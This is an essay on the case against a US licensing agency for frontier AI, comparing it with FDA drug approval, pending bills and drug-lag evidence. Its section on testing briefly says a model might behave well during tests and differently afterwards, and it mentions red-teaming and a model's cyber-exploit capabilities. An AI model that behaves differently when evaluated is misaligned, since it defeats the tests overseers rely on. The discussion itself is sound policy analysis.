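# The Case Against an FDA for AI: Agility, Expertise and Innovation Costs

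## What an FDA-style regulator for AI would do, and who opposes it

An "FDA for AI" is a proposed United States agency that would decide whether a company may release an advanced artificial intelligence (AI) model, much as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a new drug. The proposal concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability any developer has reached. No federal statute requires developers to get permission before releasing one. Supporters of the agency think that the most capable models could cause disasters, and that the companies selling them should not be the only judges of their safety. Opponents, many of them at free-market research institutes in Washington, argue that the agency could not clearly define what it was licensing, would lack the right expertise and would work too slowly. They expect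 the public to lose more from reduced innovation than it would gain from the harm prevented.

### What counts as approval regulation

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Harvard researchers Carpenter and Ezell define the FDA's method as approval regulation. The regulator requires a firm to run tests before it takes a further step, such as selling a product, and uses the results to decide whether to allow that step. Most of the rules that people compare to the FDA have either compulsory testing or a veto that depends on the tests, but not both.

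Licensing is a wider category that covers any rule forbidding an activity without prior government permission, whether or not that permission depends on experiments. A city that caps the number of taxis, for example, licenses them without requiring trial data. Registration is weaker, since a firm only has to tell the government that it or its product exists. A disclosure rule also requires the firm to hand over or publish information. For example, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers of certain powerful models to report test results, but this duty did not require them to get government approval before release.

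A government can make companies follow standards and undergo audits to check their compliance, while still leaving the release decision to them. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), joined Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other groups in a letter asking the Senate for binding standards written by government and mandatory independent audits. They did not ask for a licence in the letter. A permanent ban would be stricter than FDA-style approval, because a drug company can win approval with good enough results, but no test result would lift the ban. Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, reported on legislation that would permanently outlaw artificial superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence.

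Lawyers call rules that apply before a product's release ex ante regulation, and rules that apply afterwards, such as recalls and liability, ex post regulation. Approval is essentially ex ante, but agencies that approve products usually also have ex post powers.

Carpenter and Ezell think testing and veto power do more together than either would alone. The regulator normally sets a higher bar for launch than the firm would, so the firm tests more. And because a drug company earns most from its newest products, it will soon need the same officials' approval again, which gives it a reason to behave well now. They also point out that the main cost of such a regime is the experiments that come before the agency's decision, not the decision itself. If that carries over to AI, the cost of an approval agency would depend mostly on which tests it required.

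### How the FDA approves a drug

The Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 banned adulterated and mislabelled drugs but let firms sell drugs without seeking permission. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 required firms to submit evidence of safety before sale, though they could go ahead if the FDA didn't object in time. The Kefauver-Harris Amendments of 1962 also required proof of effectiveness and the FDA's explicit approval.

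A firm that wants to sell a new drug starts with laboratory work and animal tests. Before testing the drug in people, the firm needs Investigational New Drug status, so the FDA controls entry to human testing as well as entry to the market. Three phases of trials follow. Phase I tests for basic toxicity, usually in healthy volunteers. Phases II and III test safety and efficacy in patients with the disease, and Phase III is much larger. The FDA sees the trials and their results at roughly the same time as the firm does, though in less detail.

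The firm then compiles everything, including manufacturing data, into a new drug application, which Carpenter and Ezell describe as massive. The FDA uses this application to decide whether the firm may market the drug. The agency also reviews the proposed label, which tells doctors what the trials found.

After approving a drug, the FDA can order further studies, often called Phase IV trials, inspect factories, collect reports of side effects, change the label or take the drug off the market. This later stage works less well than the earlier ones. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of the drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that after five years companies had fulfilled 26 of their 85 commitments to do follow-up research. One plausible explanation is that an agency finds it harder to get a firm to run tests once it has approved the firm's product. That is a problem for critics of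 approval, because the tools they prefer mostly operate after release.

An AI version would review models instead of drugs. The developer would run prescribed tests, perhaps of the model's skill at cyberattacks, and send the agency the results before releasing the model. The approach may not transfer, as Carpenter and Ezell themselves list several conditions that drug regulation meets and AI may not.

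### The proposal from 2017 to 2026

The lawyer Andrew Tutt gave the idea its name in *An FDA for Algorithms*, a 2017 law review article. He proposed a federal agency that would keep certain algorithms off the market until trials showed they were safe and effective.

A Senate Judiciary subcommittee discussed the idea at a hearing on May 16, 2023, six months after the launch of ChatGPT. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, recommended an "FDA-like regulatory regime" that would weigh risks and benefits before large-scale deployment. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, also favoured licensing for powerful models. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a bipartisan framework with an independent oversight body and licensing for advanced models.

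The idea then lost support. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, the federal government came to worry more about overregulation and opposed state attempts to regulate frontier AI. The remaining agreement centred on having developers write and publish their own safety frameworks.

*Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026) dates the next shift in the debate to April 2026, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model and the model's cyber capabilities alarmed officials who had spent months dismissing such risks. In May Kevin Hassett, an economic adviser to President Trump, said that developers should have to prove models safe "just like an FDA drug". But at the G20 in September the United States rejected the idea of an FDA for AI, even though the government had by then begun to restrict some model releases without a licensing law.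 In October Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, endorsed the idea.

### The three bills before Congress

Congress had three main frontier AI proposals before it in early December 2026. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet*, published in the newsletter Transformer. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to set up evaluations of advanced models, and would allow the government to block dangerous models. Only the MONITOR Act would require approval before release.

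Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced that bill on December 3. Hashim and colleagues call it a full licensing regime. Independent verification organisations would test advanced models, and developers could not release them without approval. In September, Schiff (2026) had argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that Congress had already failed once by leaving social media companies to regulate themselves. He also praised the suggestion of placing independent monitors inside AI companies.

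The FRONTIER Act is the mildest of the three. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, both Republicans, proposed the original in July, with the Democrat Lori Trahan among its cosponsors. Its duties grew with the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary from Trahan's office, says developers would publish a report on each new or substantially modified model and tell the government about serious safety incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. The government would also license outside verifiers. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally signed on to the new version, which contains no binding federal safety standards.

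The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats, Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, and one Republican, Celeste Maloy, is harder to classify. Hashim and colleagues judge it the strongest of the three proposals but do not describe it as a licensing regime. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before any deployment, including internal use. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could stop a release that looked unacceptably dangerous. The regulator could also limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow. Most of this would take effect only after 18 months.

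Compulsory tests plus a veto come very close to Carpenter and Ezell's definition of approval regulation, so critics of such regulation have reason to oppose the SAFE draft too. On this description, the draft differs from the MONITOR Act when the government does nothing. A developer under MONITOR would have to wait, while a developer under SAFE whose model met the standards could apparently proceed unless the Secretary stepped in. Drug law moved from a rule like SAFE's in 1938, when the FDA had to object to stop a sale, to one like MONITOR's in 1962, when it had to consent before a sale could begin.

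The bills also differ over who does the testing. SAFE assigns it to government staff, and the other two rely on independent organisations. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments on a proposed framework that also relies on private assessors. It notes that an industry of such assessors would have to start from scratch, and that government testing could be faster and more independent, with only about five frontier labs to cover.

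### The critics and their alternative

Adam Thierer is one of the most persistent opponents of such an agency. He is a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, and previously worked at the Mercatus Center, which published his book *Permissionless Innovation*. The title refers to his central principle, that society should allow new technology by default and deal with specific harms as they appear. He contrasts it with the precautionary principle, under which developers must show that a technology is safe before they use it.

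In the R Street Institute's *Weekend Interview*, Thierer accepted that the case for precaution is stronger when a harm is "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, and catastrophic", and gave weaponised robots as an example of a harmful technology. Supporters of an AI agency mostly fear events that would be catastrophic and irreversible but whose probability nobody can state with confidence. Thierer's test would exclude all such events if high probability is a requirement, but it might include some if severity can outweigh doubts about probability.

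He and Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, responded to the Senate hearing within weeks in the R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"*. Their main objection concerns expertise. Congress creates specialised agencies to gather knowledge it lacks, they write, but AI's risks in transport or policing are quite different from its risks in music or gaming, and dozens of existing agencies already have the policy expertise to judge particular uses. An agency covering every use would become "a miniature version of all of government". They also warn of regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the firms it regulates instead of the public. Established AI companies would help write the first rules and would gain from any rule that raised their rivals' costs, and Thierer and Chilson were struck by how warmly the senators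 had received Altman. They also object to compulsory audits and impact assessments on grounds of speed, because developers update AI systems weekly or even daily. That objection applies at least as strongly to a regime in which developers must wait for a regulator's decision.

Thierer and Chilson would rely on existing agencies and courts instead of creating a new agency. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the Consumer Product Safety Commission and the FDA can already recall unsafe products, the Federal Trade Commission can pursue unfair or deceptive practices, and courts apply the common law. If all of these failed to address a serious risk, Thierer and Chilson would first strengthen the agency that knows the industry. In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "White House Overreach on AI"*, Thierer also proposed voluntary standards that companies and other interested parties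 develop together, more money for fraud enforcement where agencies need it, and a rule of thumb that regulation should focus on what AI systems do, not how developers build them. He credited that last point to Obernolte, who two years later sponsored the FRONTIER Act, which includes independent audits.

These tools work well for a faulty driverless car or a fraudulent chatbot. It is less clear which existing agency could withdraw a general-purpose model that had become dangerous in several industries at once. A July 2026 bill from Representative Ted Lieu, described in Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026), would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies. This kind of targeted, after-the-fact power could fill the gap without a licensing requirement.

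Thierer's position on frontier models has also moved closer to his opponents'. Thierer (2025), in *Submitted Statement of Adam Thierer*, told a House subcommittee that America's "try-first" approach had beaten Europe's "regulate-first" one, and asked Congress to override state laws on frontier models. But he wanted the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, to oversee the safety and security of these models instead, and said Congress could give it more authority and funding. He was also open to light transparency requirements and tailored liability rules. CAISI is in the Commerce Department, where all three bills would place their regulator. The two sides therefore disagree less about whether Washington needs a specialist body for frontier models than about whether that body should have the power to refuse approval.

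Carpenter and Ezell reply directly to the argument from existing tools. In medicine and many other fields, approval operates alongside liability, professional standards and self-regulation, so the usefulness of those tools does not by itself count against approval. They concede that the combination can involve friction and waste, and they take no position on whether approval is the best policy even for drugs. Their reply is sound, though it does not settle whether approval is worthwhile. Critics still need to show that a veto would add too little protection to outweigh its drawbacks, which is harder than showing that other remedies exist.

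Thierer and Chilson supply most of the premises for that claim, and writers on drug regulation supply the one about delay, from evidence that slow approvals have kept useful medicines from patients. In full, the argument runs:

1. An approval agency needs a clearly defined thing to approve, and AI, as a general-purpose technology that developers keep changing, does not provide one.
2. The agency would lack the expertise to judge models, because the relevant knowledge depends on how people use them and existing agencies already hold it.
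3. Requiring approval delays and deters beneficial products, and the record of drug regulation shows that this harm can exceed the harm prevented.
4. AI changes faster than an agency can review it, so delay would cost even more than it does in medicine.
5. Approval would raise barriers to entry, and the leading companies would capture the agency and use it against competitors.
6. Existing agencies, recalls, consumer protection law, courts and voluntary standards, with targeted rules for proven gaps, can control the serious harms at lower cost.
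7. Therefore Congress should not require government approval before the release of AI models.

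## Whether an agency could define and assess the models it licenses

The critics' first premise is that AI offers a regulator nothing as stable to approve as a drug. Once the FDA has approved a drug, every later batch must contain the same compound, so doctors can use what they learn from one patient to help treat the next.

### What the agency would be approving

Carpenter and Ezell list the conditions that allow approval to work for drugs. The product and its makers are identifiable. Tests can measure the risk, and the regulator can see whether a firm has run them. The regulator can detect when someone develops or sells drugs outside the system. All of this is easier when the number of firms is manageable and doctors, hospitals and insurers help police the market. An unapproved drug is hard to sell widely partly because insurers won't pay for it.

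Developers are the easiest companies in AI to identify. Few can afford to train a frontier model, and training one takes so much computing power that data-centre operators could detect an unreported run. The companies that deploy models are much more numerous and varied, and they often lack both the expertise and the access to test a model thoroughly. Regulators also have far less information about AI labs than about banks. US agencies employed over 60,000 bank examiners in 2022 and collected hundreds of indicators from each large bank every quarter, whereas Carpenter and Ezell found AI developers' documentation inconsistent and incomplete.

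Approval at the point of release would also come too late for some risks. A drug that fails its trials usually goes unused and harms nobody, but a thief can steal a trained model, or its developer can use it internally, before any regulator has considered its release. Some proposals therefore also require approval before training.

The product is harder to define. If a lab trained a new frontier model and wanted to sell access to it, an approval law would plainly apply, because the model is new and the lab is known.

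After a model is licensed, the lab may update it to fix bugs and improve its coding. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, by Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, points out that updates can change how a model behaves and how easily people can misuse it. Regulators would therefore have to specify how large an update must be before the developer has to reapply. Requiring approval for every update would delay security fixes, but requiring it for none would let a lab get a weak model approved and then turn it into a dangerous one.

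Next, a customer fine-tunes the model, training it further on the customer's own data. This can remove safeguards, and the lab may not know what the customer has done. But requiring each customer to apply for a license would bring many ordinary businesses under an agency that Congress had set up to oversee a few labs.

Finally, another firm uses the model to build an agent, adding software, known as scaffolding, that lets it browse the web, run code and work through long tasks. The model is unchanged, but the combined system may be able to do things the lab never tested. An agency that approved only models would have nothing new to review, while one that approved systems would have to review every such product.

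The law can draw these lines even if the technology doesn't. As Carpenter and Ezell note, drug law partly created its own regulated unit through categories such as "New Molecular Entity". *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for AI approval modelled mainly on how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft, has an answer for every step of the example:

- **The new model** needs approval if its training takes more than 10²⁶ computing operations.
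- **The update** does not normally take the model off the market. The lab notifies the regulator when it fine-tunes the model to fix a safety or security problem, and evaluators repeat some of the tests if the change is significant.
- **The customer's version** needs no separate approval, but if the lab plans to let customers fine-tune the model, the original tests should take that into account.
- **The agent** needs no approval either. The original tests should allow for existing scaffolding, and the regulator and the lab retest the model as new techniques appear.

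This is workable, but it depends heavily on the original tests covering what other people will do with the model. People could also dispute which changes are significant. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) points out that, since the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision, courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. A judge could therefore end up deciding what counts as a new model.

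### Thresholds for models and for companies

The 10²⁶ threshold is based on training compute, the number of operations used to train a model. Training compute is an attractive trigger because developers can estimate it in advance and regulators can check it, but *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that it has become a poor guide to what a model can do. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, used the same threshold. Around that time OpenAI released o1, which gained much of its ability from computing power spent while answering a question. A smaller version, o1-mini, could beat many frontier models at maths and coding but almost certainly fell below the threshold.

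It is also unclear what to count. A lab may use one model to generate training data for another, or restart a training run that failed halfway. If a regulated model designs a more efficient successor, the successor might escape regulation because it needed less compute. *Certified Safe* treats the weakening of the threshold as a serious unsolved problem. It notes that a model from late 2023 outperformed the best model of 2021 on a standard benchmark, though the older model had 40 times as many parameters.

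A threshold based on capabilities would be tied directly to the danger. For example, a model might need approval if it could carry out a serious cyberattack on its own, however much compute it took to train. But someone would have to test the model to find out whether the law applied, and a developer that wanted to avoid regulation would have a reason not to test it. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that people still disagree about which properties are dangerous and how to measure them.

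They propose regulating large developers instead. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Such a company might have to report regularly on new capabilities in all its models, and disclose any major decision likely to increase capabilities substantially, whether it called the result a new model or an update. The law would then not need to define where one model ends and the next begins. The rules could also cover risks not tied to a particular model, such as sabotage by an employee or the theft of a valuable algorithm. American law often regulates banks and insurers at the company level, because their products change quickly.

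This works better for reporting than for approval. A developer unsure whether an update is a "major decision" can disclose it anyway with little trouble, but a developer that must wait for permission needs to know exactly when to wait. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open whether the companies should face light transparency duties or something closer to nuclear licensing. They also admit that their trigger would miss smaller developers if dangerous capabilities spread, and that they have no very good answer to this. In the example above, the trigger would probably miss both the customer and the agent builder.

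The objection that the regulated unit is hard to define is therefore strongest against a law that requires approval for every version of every system. A law that covered only major releases from the largest labs would make it much clearer what needs a license, but would leave most later modifications to other rules.

### Whether one agency could know enough

In their R Street Institute essay, Thierer and Chilson object to a new AI agency, arguing that existing agencies already know the fields in which people use AI. They accept that AI has a common core of technical knowledge and that collecting it in one place may have some advantage. But they argue that an agency with only this knowledge could not judge uses of AI, while one with authority over all uses would become what they call a "shadow legislator", replacing Congress and parts of other agencies.

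The FDA's experience with AI gives them some support. Guha and colleagues report that the agency had approved over 500 AI medical devices by October 2022, the first in 1995. Its reviewers knew what each device was for, but a general-purpose model has no single purpose, so a realistic test for it is harder to design than, say, a crash test for a car.

The dilemma is a weaker objection to an agency that assesses only whether a model can break into well-defended networks, help someone make a biological weapon or do something comparably catastrophic. Agencies that oversee cars and consumer products have little reason to know whether a model can do these things, and pooling technical knowledge would help most in assessing them.

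CAISI already does some of this work. In August 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute, it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to new models before and after release. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek that covered cyber skills, software engineering and resistance to hijacking. Federal staff can evidently measure some important capabilities without knowing how every industry uses AI. But OpenAI and Anthropic gave access voluntarily, and measuring a capability is only part of deciding whether a company may release the model.

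A narrow agency might also expand its scope. *Certified Safe* concentrates on catastrophic and national-security risks, but its proposed requirements would cover bias and misinformation too. Thierer and Chilson fear this kind of expansion, which here appears in a supporter's own proposal.

Benefits are harder to assess. The FDA can approve a drug with serious side effects if the drug does enough good, and an AI agency would face similar choices, because a skill that helps attackers find a flaw in software also helps defenders fix it. *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* (Lyons, 2026) recounts that after Anthropic decided not to release Mythos publicly in April 2026, it gave access to a small group of companies, including Amazon and Google, to strengthen cyber defences. Deciding who should have such a model, and when, requires knowledge of how hospitals, banks and software firms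 would use it. The critics are right that other parts of government hold much of this knowledge. A narrow agency could identify a model's dangers, but it would need other agencies' help to decide whether the benefits justified accepting them.

Still, an agency doesn't need all its expertise on the first day. The AI Now Institute argues that the FDA greatly expanded public understanding of drugs because companies had to do and document research before selling them. *Certified Safe* describes a case from 1937 that shows what could happen without that requirement. The maker of a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide checked its flavour, appearance and fragrance but not its toxicity. The medicine contained a poison, and more than 100 people died. Chemists identified the poison once they looked for it, but the law had not required anyone to look before the medicine went on sale.

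The comparison is imperfect because frontier labs today do test for danger, but an agency with the power to demand their data could compare results across companies. That power would not be enough by itself, since drug regulation also depended on advances in pharmacology and statistics, as Carpenter and Ezell note. The AI Now Institute thinks the FDA's methods fit particular applications of AI better than the general models underneath them, because it may be impossible to list all of a general model's possible harms in advance. For general models it suggests looking to financial regulation, where Ball, formerly of the Mercatus Center, and Ramakrishnan also look for precedents.

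### Whether tests can show that a model is safe

Lyons, who writes for the American Enterprise Institute, draws on the work of a colleague, Bronwyn Howell, to question whether any agency could certify a model as safe. A drug's chemical properties are fixed, so its risks are bounded and researchers can measure them. A language model's behaviour depends on billions of parameters and a nearly infinite range of inputs and uses. Developers with full access to their own models still can't eliminate hallucinations (false statements presented as fact), so Lyons sees little reason to expect government reviewers to do better. Certification might reduce some risks, but it would offer "at most a false sense of security".

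The argument conflates two forms of ignorance that Carpenter and Ezell distinguish. Under Knightian uncertainty, people can list the possible outcomes but can't assign probabilities to them. Under what they call deep ambiguity, people can't even imagine all the outcomes. Lyons's "unknown unknowns" fall under deep ambiguity, and no regulator can write a test for a harm that nobody has thought of. But AI-assisted cyberattacks are a known possibility, and evaluators can test whether a model can carry one out even if they can't say how likely an attack is.

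Even so, drug reviewers have a much easier task. They know to look for liver damage because many drugs put heavy demands on the liver, and they have enough patients and past data to estimate how often it occurs. AI has no comparable record of rare, large-scale disasters. Much AI testing is red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Carpenter and Ezell compare it to the stress tests that financial regulators ran before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. A model might also learn to behave well during tests and differently afterwards.

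The difficulty of measuring a model's risk may count against release as much as against requiring approval. If the regulator can't measure the risk, the developer probably can't either, so either one would be deciding without knowing how dangerous the model is. That uncertainty alone doesn't settle whether the default should be to release or to block, but it does limit what an agency can reasonably demand. Requiring proof of safety against every possible harm would amount to a ban, since no developer could supply it. Developers could meet a requirement to pass specified tests, though passing would be weaker evidence of safety.

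Such tests were useful in the case of Mythos. Anthropic's own testing found that the model could identify and exploit vulnerabilities throughout the digital economy, and the company held it back. Lyons uses the case to show that companies can police themselves, as Anthropic did here, but it also shows that testers can find a serious danger before release. An agency with the same results would have had good grounds to refuse or restrict approval. If the testers had found nothing, the agency would have learned much less, and the public might have read too much into the pass, so the warning about false security is fair on that point.

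Carpenter and Ezell consider approval regulation a poor fit for frontier AI at present, above all because AI lacks established indicators of catastrophic risk, but also because rigorous testing would be hard to enforce. But they say their analysis is not "an impossibility result". Drug approval took most of a century to develop, and lighter rules, such as registration and incident reporting, could help regulators learn what a stricter system would need. They acknowledge that, under this gradual approach, the worst harms might arrive before regulators have learned enough.

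*Certified Safe* tries to design the stricter system now. A developer would need permission both to train a large model and to release it. Before training, the developer would predict the model's abilities at several stages and describe its own safety and security measures. The regulator could pause training if the model turned out far more capable than predicted. As training continued, the developer and the regulator would agree on requirements for release and on experiments to check them. The developer would then run the experiments, and the regulator, with full access to the model, would repeat a sample of them and could add private tests.

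*Certified Safe* doesn't list the requirements an AI model would have to meet. The FAA has such a list for aircraft, and can require that a twin-engine airliner be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2 percent from 400 feet above the runway, or that its emergency lights work for at least ten minutes. The paper classes both writing the list for AI and proving that a model meets it as "deep" challenges, meaning that approval can't succeed without significant further work on them. Evaluators have gained experience since 2024, but finding a dangerous capability is still easier than showing that a model has none. The proposal makes a good case that an agency could run an orderly review, but doesn't yet show that the review would establish safety.

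### The free-speech objection

Thierer and Chilson also raise a constitutional problem. They write in the R Street Institute essay that if "code is speech", then algorithms are speech too. They were objecting to compulsory audits, which they feared politicians would use to meddle with online speech, but the point applies more strongly to approval. A rule that forbids people to publish something until an official permits it is a prior restraint, and American courts are especially suspicious of such rules. Because language models generate text, and developers choose what text they should produce or refuse to produce, a licence to release one could look like a licence to publish.

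The AI Now Institute accepts that developers' choices about training data and blocked prompts resemble content moderation on social media, which courts may protect as editorial judgement. Disclosure rules may be easier to defend. In a case about a Texas social media law, which the Supreme Court returned to the lower courts in 2024, the Knight First Amendment Institute argued that judges should assess the law's disclosure requirements under *Zauderer*, an earlier decision which gives the government more freedom to require companies to disclose factual and uncontroversial information. On this reasoning, a duty to report a model's test results might survive a First Amendment challenge. The AI Now Institute also suggests that regulating the sale of a product may be safer than regulating its marketing, as the FDA does, because marketing is more clearly speech.

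None of this establishes that the government may refuse a release, since stopping a company from offering a model at all goes further than making it disclose more. An agency would probably have a stronger case if it tested whether a model could break into a network than if it judged whether the model's answers were accurate or fair. Its case might be weaker against a developer that wanted to let anyone download a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), since that is closer to publishing than to selling a service.

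## What the history of drug approval shows about the cost of delay

A regulator that decides whether a product may go on sale can err by approving one that does serious harm (wrongful approval) or by holding back one that would have done good (wrongful delay). The critics' third premise is that wrongful delay at the FDA has caused more deaths than strict review has prevented, and that an AI agency would repeat the pattern. Much of their evidence dates from the 1960s to the 1980s, when many drugs reached American patients years after they reached British patients, a gap economists called the drug lag.

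### Why officials may be too cautious

The usual explanation for the drug lag is that officials get blamed for approving a harmful drug but not for delaying a good one, so those who want to avoid trouble ask for more data. Sam Kazman of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, made this argument around 1990 in *Deadly Overcaution*. When the FDA approves a drug that kills people, newspapers report the deaths and Congress holds hearings, but people who die waiting for a good drug usually never know it existed. Alexander Schmidt, a former head of the agency, said he couldn't find a single congressional investigation into a failure to approve a drug, while hearings criticising approvals were too frequent to count.

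The pharmacologist William Wardell, a leading critic of the FDA, gave a more sympathetic reason for its caution. A new drug can go almost overnight from trials in a few hundred or a few thousand patients to use by several million, under much looser supervision. Wardell thought it natural for an agency facing that uncertainty to lean towards being careful.

But the FDA sometimes faces pressure to approve drugs faster, too. Congress held hearings on the drug lag in 1979, and the FDA responded with a fast track for important drugs, according to Gieringer (1985), in *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval*. Officials have also approved drugs despite clear warnings. The Los Angeles Times' *POSICOR* describes how, in early 1997, officials learned of 142 sudden deaths in an unfinished study of a heart drug. Nobody outside the study knew how many of the dead had taken the drug and how many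 a placebo. The FDA could have waited a year or more to find out, but it approved the drug without the answer. The manufacturer withdrew Posicor the following year because it interacted dangerously with other medicines.

An AI agency might face more balanced pressure than the FDA did in the 1970s. The people who would have benefited from a model's earlier release would be just as hard to identify, but its developer could be one of the richest companies in the world and would object loudly to the delay.

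### Beta blockers, AIDS drugs, COVID tests and genetic tests

Thierer and Chilson applied the argument to AI in spring 2026, after Hassett compared model releases to drug approvals. In *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, they describe an "invisible graveyard" of people who died while the FDA held back effective treatments.

Their main example is beta blockers, a class of heart drugs. They write that the FDA approved propranolol in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, and waited until 1978 to approve it for high blood pressure and angina. They estimate that this and related delays led to thousands of deaths a year. *Theory, Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020), from the website FDAReview.org, gives the same dates, but Kazman writes that the delay lasted from 1967 to 1976.

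The best-known death estimate concerns a different beta blocker, practolol, and came out of an argument in 1978. Donald Kennedy, who then led the FDA, had defended the delays by arguing that some beta blockers might cause tumours, so the agency was right to require long animal studies before large numbers of people took them for years. Wardell replied that proper use of practolol could be saving 10,000 American lives a year, mainly by preventing deaths after heart attacks. His figure was a projection of what good treatment could achieve, not a count of actual deaths. Practolol was also an awkward choice, because it severely damaged some patients' eyes and abdominal tissue, and its maker withdrew the tablets from general use in Britain in the mid-1970s. Wardell thought that by 1978 doctors could keep such harm trivial compared with the benefit.

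Earlier approval of beta-blockers would probably have saved fewer than the 10,000 people a year that Wardell estimated, because doctors don't always prescribe approved drugs. UCSF's *Wider use of beta-blockers after heart attacks could save thousands of lives* (2000) reported research showing that doctors were still not prescribing them to many patients who needed them. But even a fifth of Wardell's figure would mean 2,000 deaths a year, which makes the delay a serious case against the FDA.

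The other three examples come without death estimates:

- **AIDS drugs.** In October 1988 more than 1,000 people protested outside the FDA's headquarters to demand access to experimental treatments. The agency then made access easier, which suggests that its earlier rules had been stricter than necessary. But it had already reviewed AZT, the first approved AIDS drug, in a record 107 days. Most of the other drugs that patients wanted were still in trials, and some of them didn't work.
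- **COVID tests.** In February 2020 American laboratories needed emergency authorisation before they could use their own tests, and the FDA relaxed this rule only at the end of the month. Cases were growing exponentially, so a few weeks mattered a great deal. The rule did more damage because the government's own test kit was faulty.
- **Genetic tests.** In 2013 the FDA ordered the company 23andMe to stop selling health reports based on customers' saliva, partly because a false result about cancer risk could lead someone to have needless surgery. It began to allow such reports again in 2015. This is the closest of the four cases to AI, since the product was information and the harm depended on what people did with it.

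### How many lives the delays cost

Thierer and Chilson also cite broader estimates of tens of thousands of deaths per decade. Gieringer made an estimate of this size in a 1985 paper, which attributed 21,000 to 120,000 deaths per decade to FDA delay.

Gieringer started with the fall in American death rates from diseases that drugs had helped to treat, such as high blood pressure, stroke and tuberculosis. He then estimated how much of each fall was due to drugs, using what he called "best guess" figures drawn from mortality statistics and conversations with medical experts. For 1960 to 1977, he arrived at 33 to 68 fewer deaths a year per 100,000 people. He also assumed that a delay postpones all of a drug's benefits equally, so a one-year delay to a drug that saves 1,000 lives a year would result in 1,000 deaths.

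By a rough calculation, a decade of progress at that rate would prevent about 43,000 to 88,000 deaths a year in a population of 220 million. Gieringer cites a government study that found that four of five foreign countries approved drugs 6 to 18 months faster. A delay of that length would cause between 21,000 and 132,000 deaths, which is close to his published range. His estimate is therefore plausible, but it depends heavily on guesses about how much of the progress is due to drugs.

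Gieringer compared this with the harm that strict review had prevented. He looked at drug disasters in countries with looser rules and concluded that the FDA's extra caution avoided about 5,000 casualties per decade, or 10,000 in the worst case. By these figures, the delays caused at least twice as many deaths as the caution prevented. But the other countries had drug regulators too, so his comparison is evidence that the FDA was too strict, not that governments shouldn't require approval.

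### New drugs before and after 1962

Delay is only part of the cost, since some drugs never reach the market. The economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure this loss in 1973. Using data from 1948 to 1962, he built a statistical model that predicted the number of new drugs each year, mainly from the size of the prescription market two years earlier. The model predicted about 41 a year after the 1962 law, which required proof of effectiveness, but the actual average was 16. He found little sign that the share of ineffective drugs had fallen, and estimated that the law cost consumers $350–450 million, against benefits of about $100 million.

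Gieringer agreed with Peltzman's general conclusion but listed several problems with the study. The decline in new drugs began months before the law took effect, and other countries had a similar decline. Drug companies may have become more careful on their own after the thalidomide disaster. Peltzman also measured benefits by sales, although worthless medicines have often sold well. Even so, a later study by Steven Wiggins, using only data from the 1970s, found that regulation had cut new drug introductions by 60 percent. The law probably reduced innovation, but by less than the fall from 41 to 16 suggests.

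Comparisons with Britain avoid some of these problems, because British medicine was of a similar standard. Wardell and his colleague Louis Lasagna found that 98 drugs became available in only one of the two countries between 1962 and 1971, 77 of them in Britain. A gap remained between 1977 and 1987, when 114 of the 204 new drugs introduced in the United States had already been on sale in Britain, for an average of more than five years.

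American patients don't seem to have gained much safety in return. *Theory, Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* cites a study that found that about 3 percent of approved drugs were withdrawn for safety reasons in the United States, 3 percent in Spain and 4 percent in Britain. But a withdrawal rate counts a drug that injured ten people the same as one that injured ten thousand, so it is a poor measure of the disasters that strict review is supposed to prevent.

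A German company began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and the drug eventually reached more than 40 countries. In the United States, an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, held up the application while she looked into reports of nerve damage. News then arrived from abroad that the drug caused severe birth defects. It harmed thousands of children in other countries, but very few in the United States.

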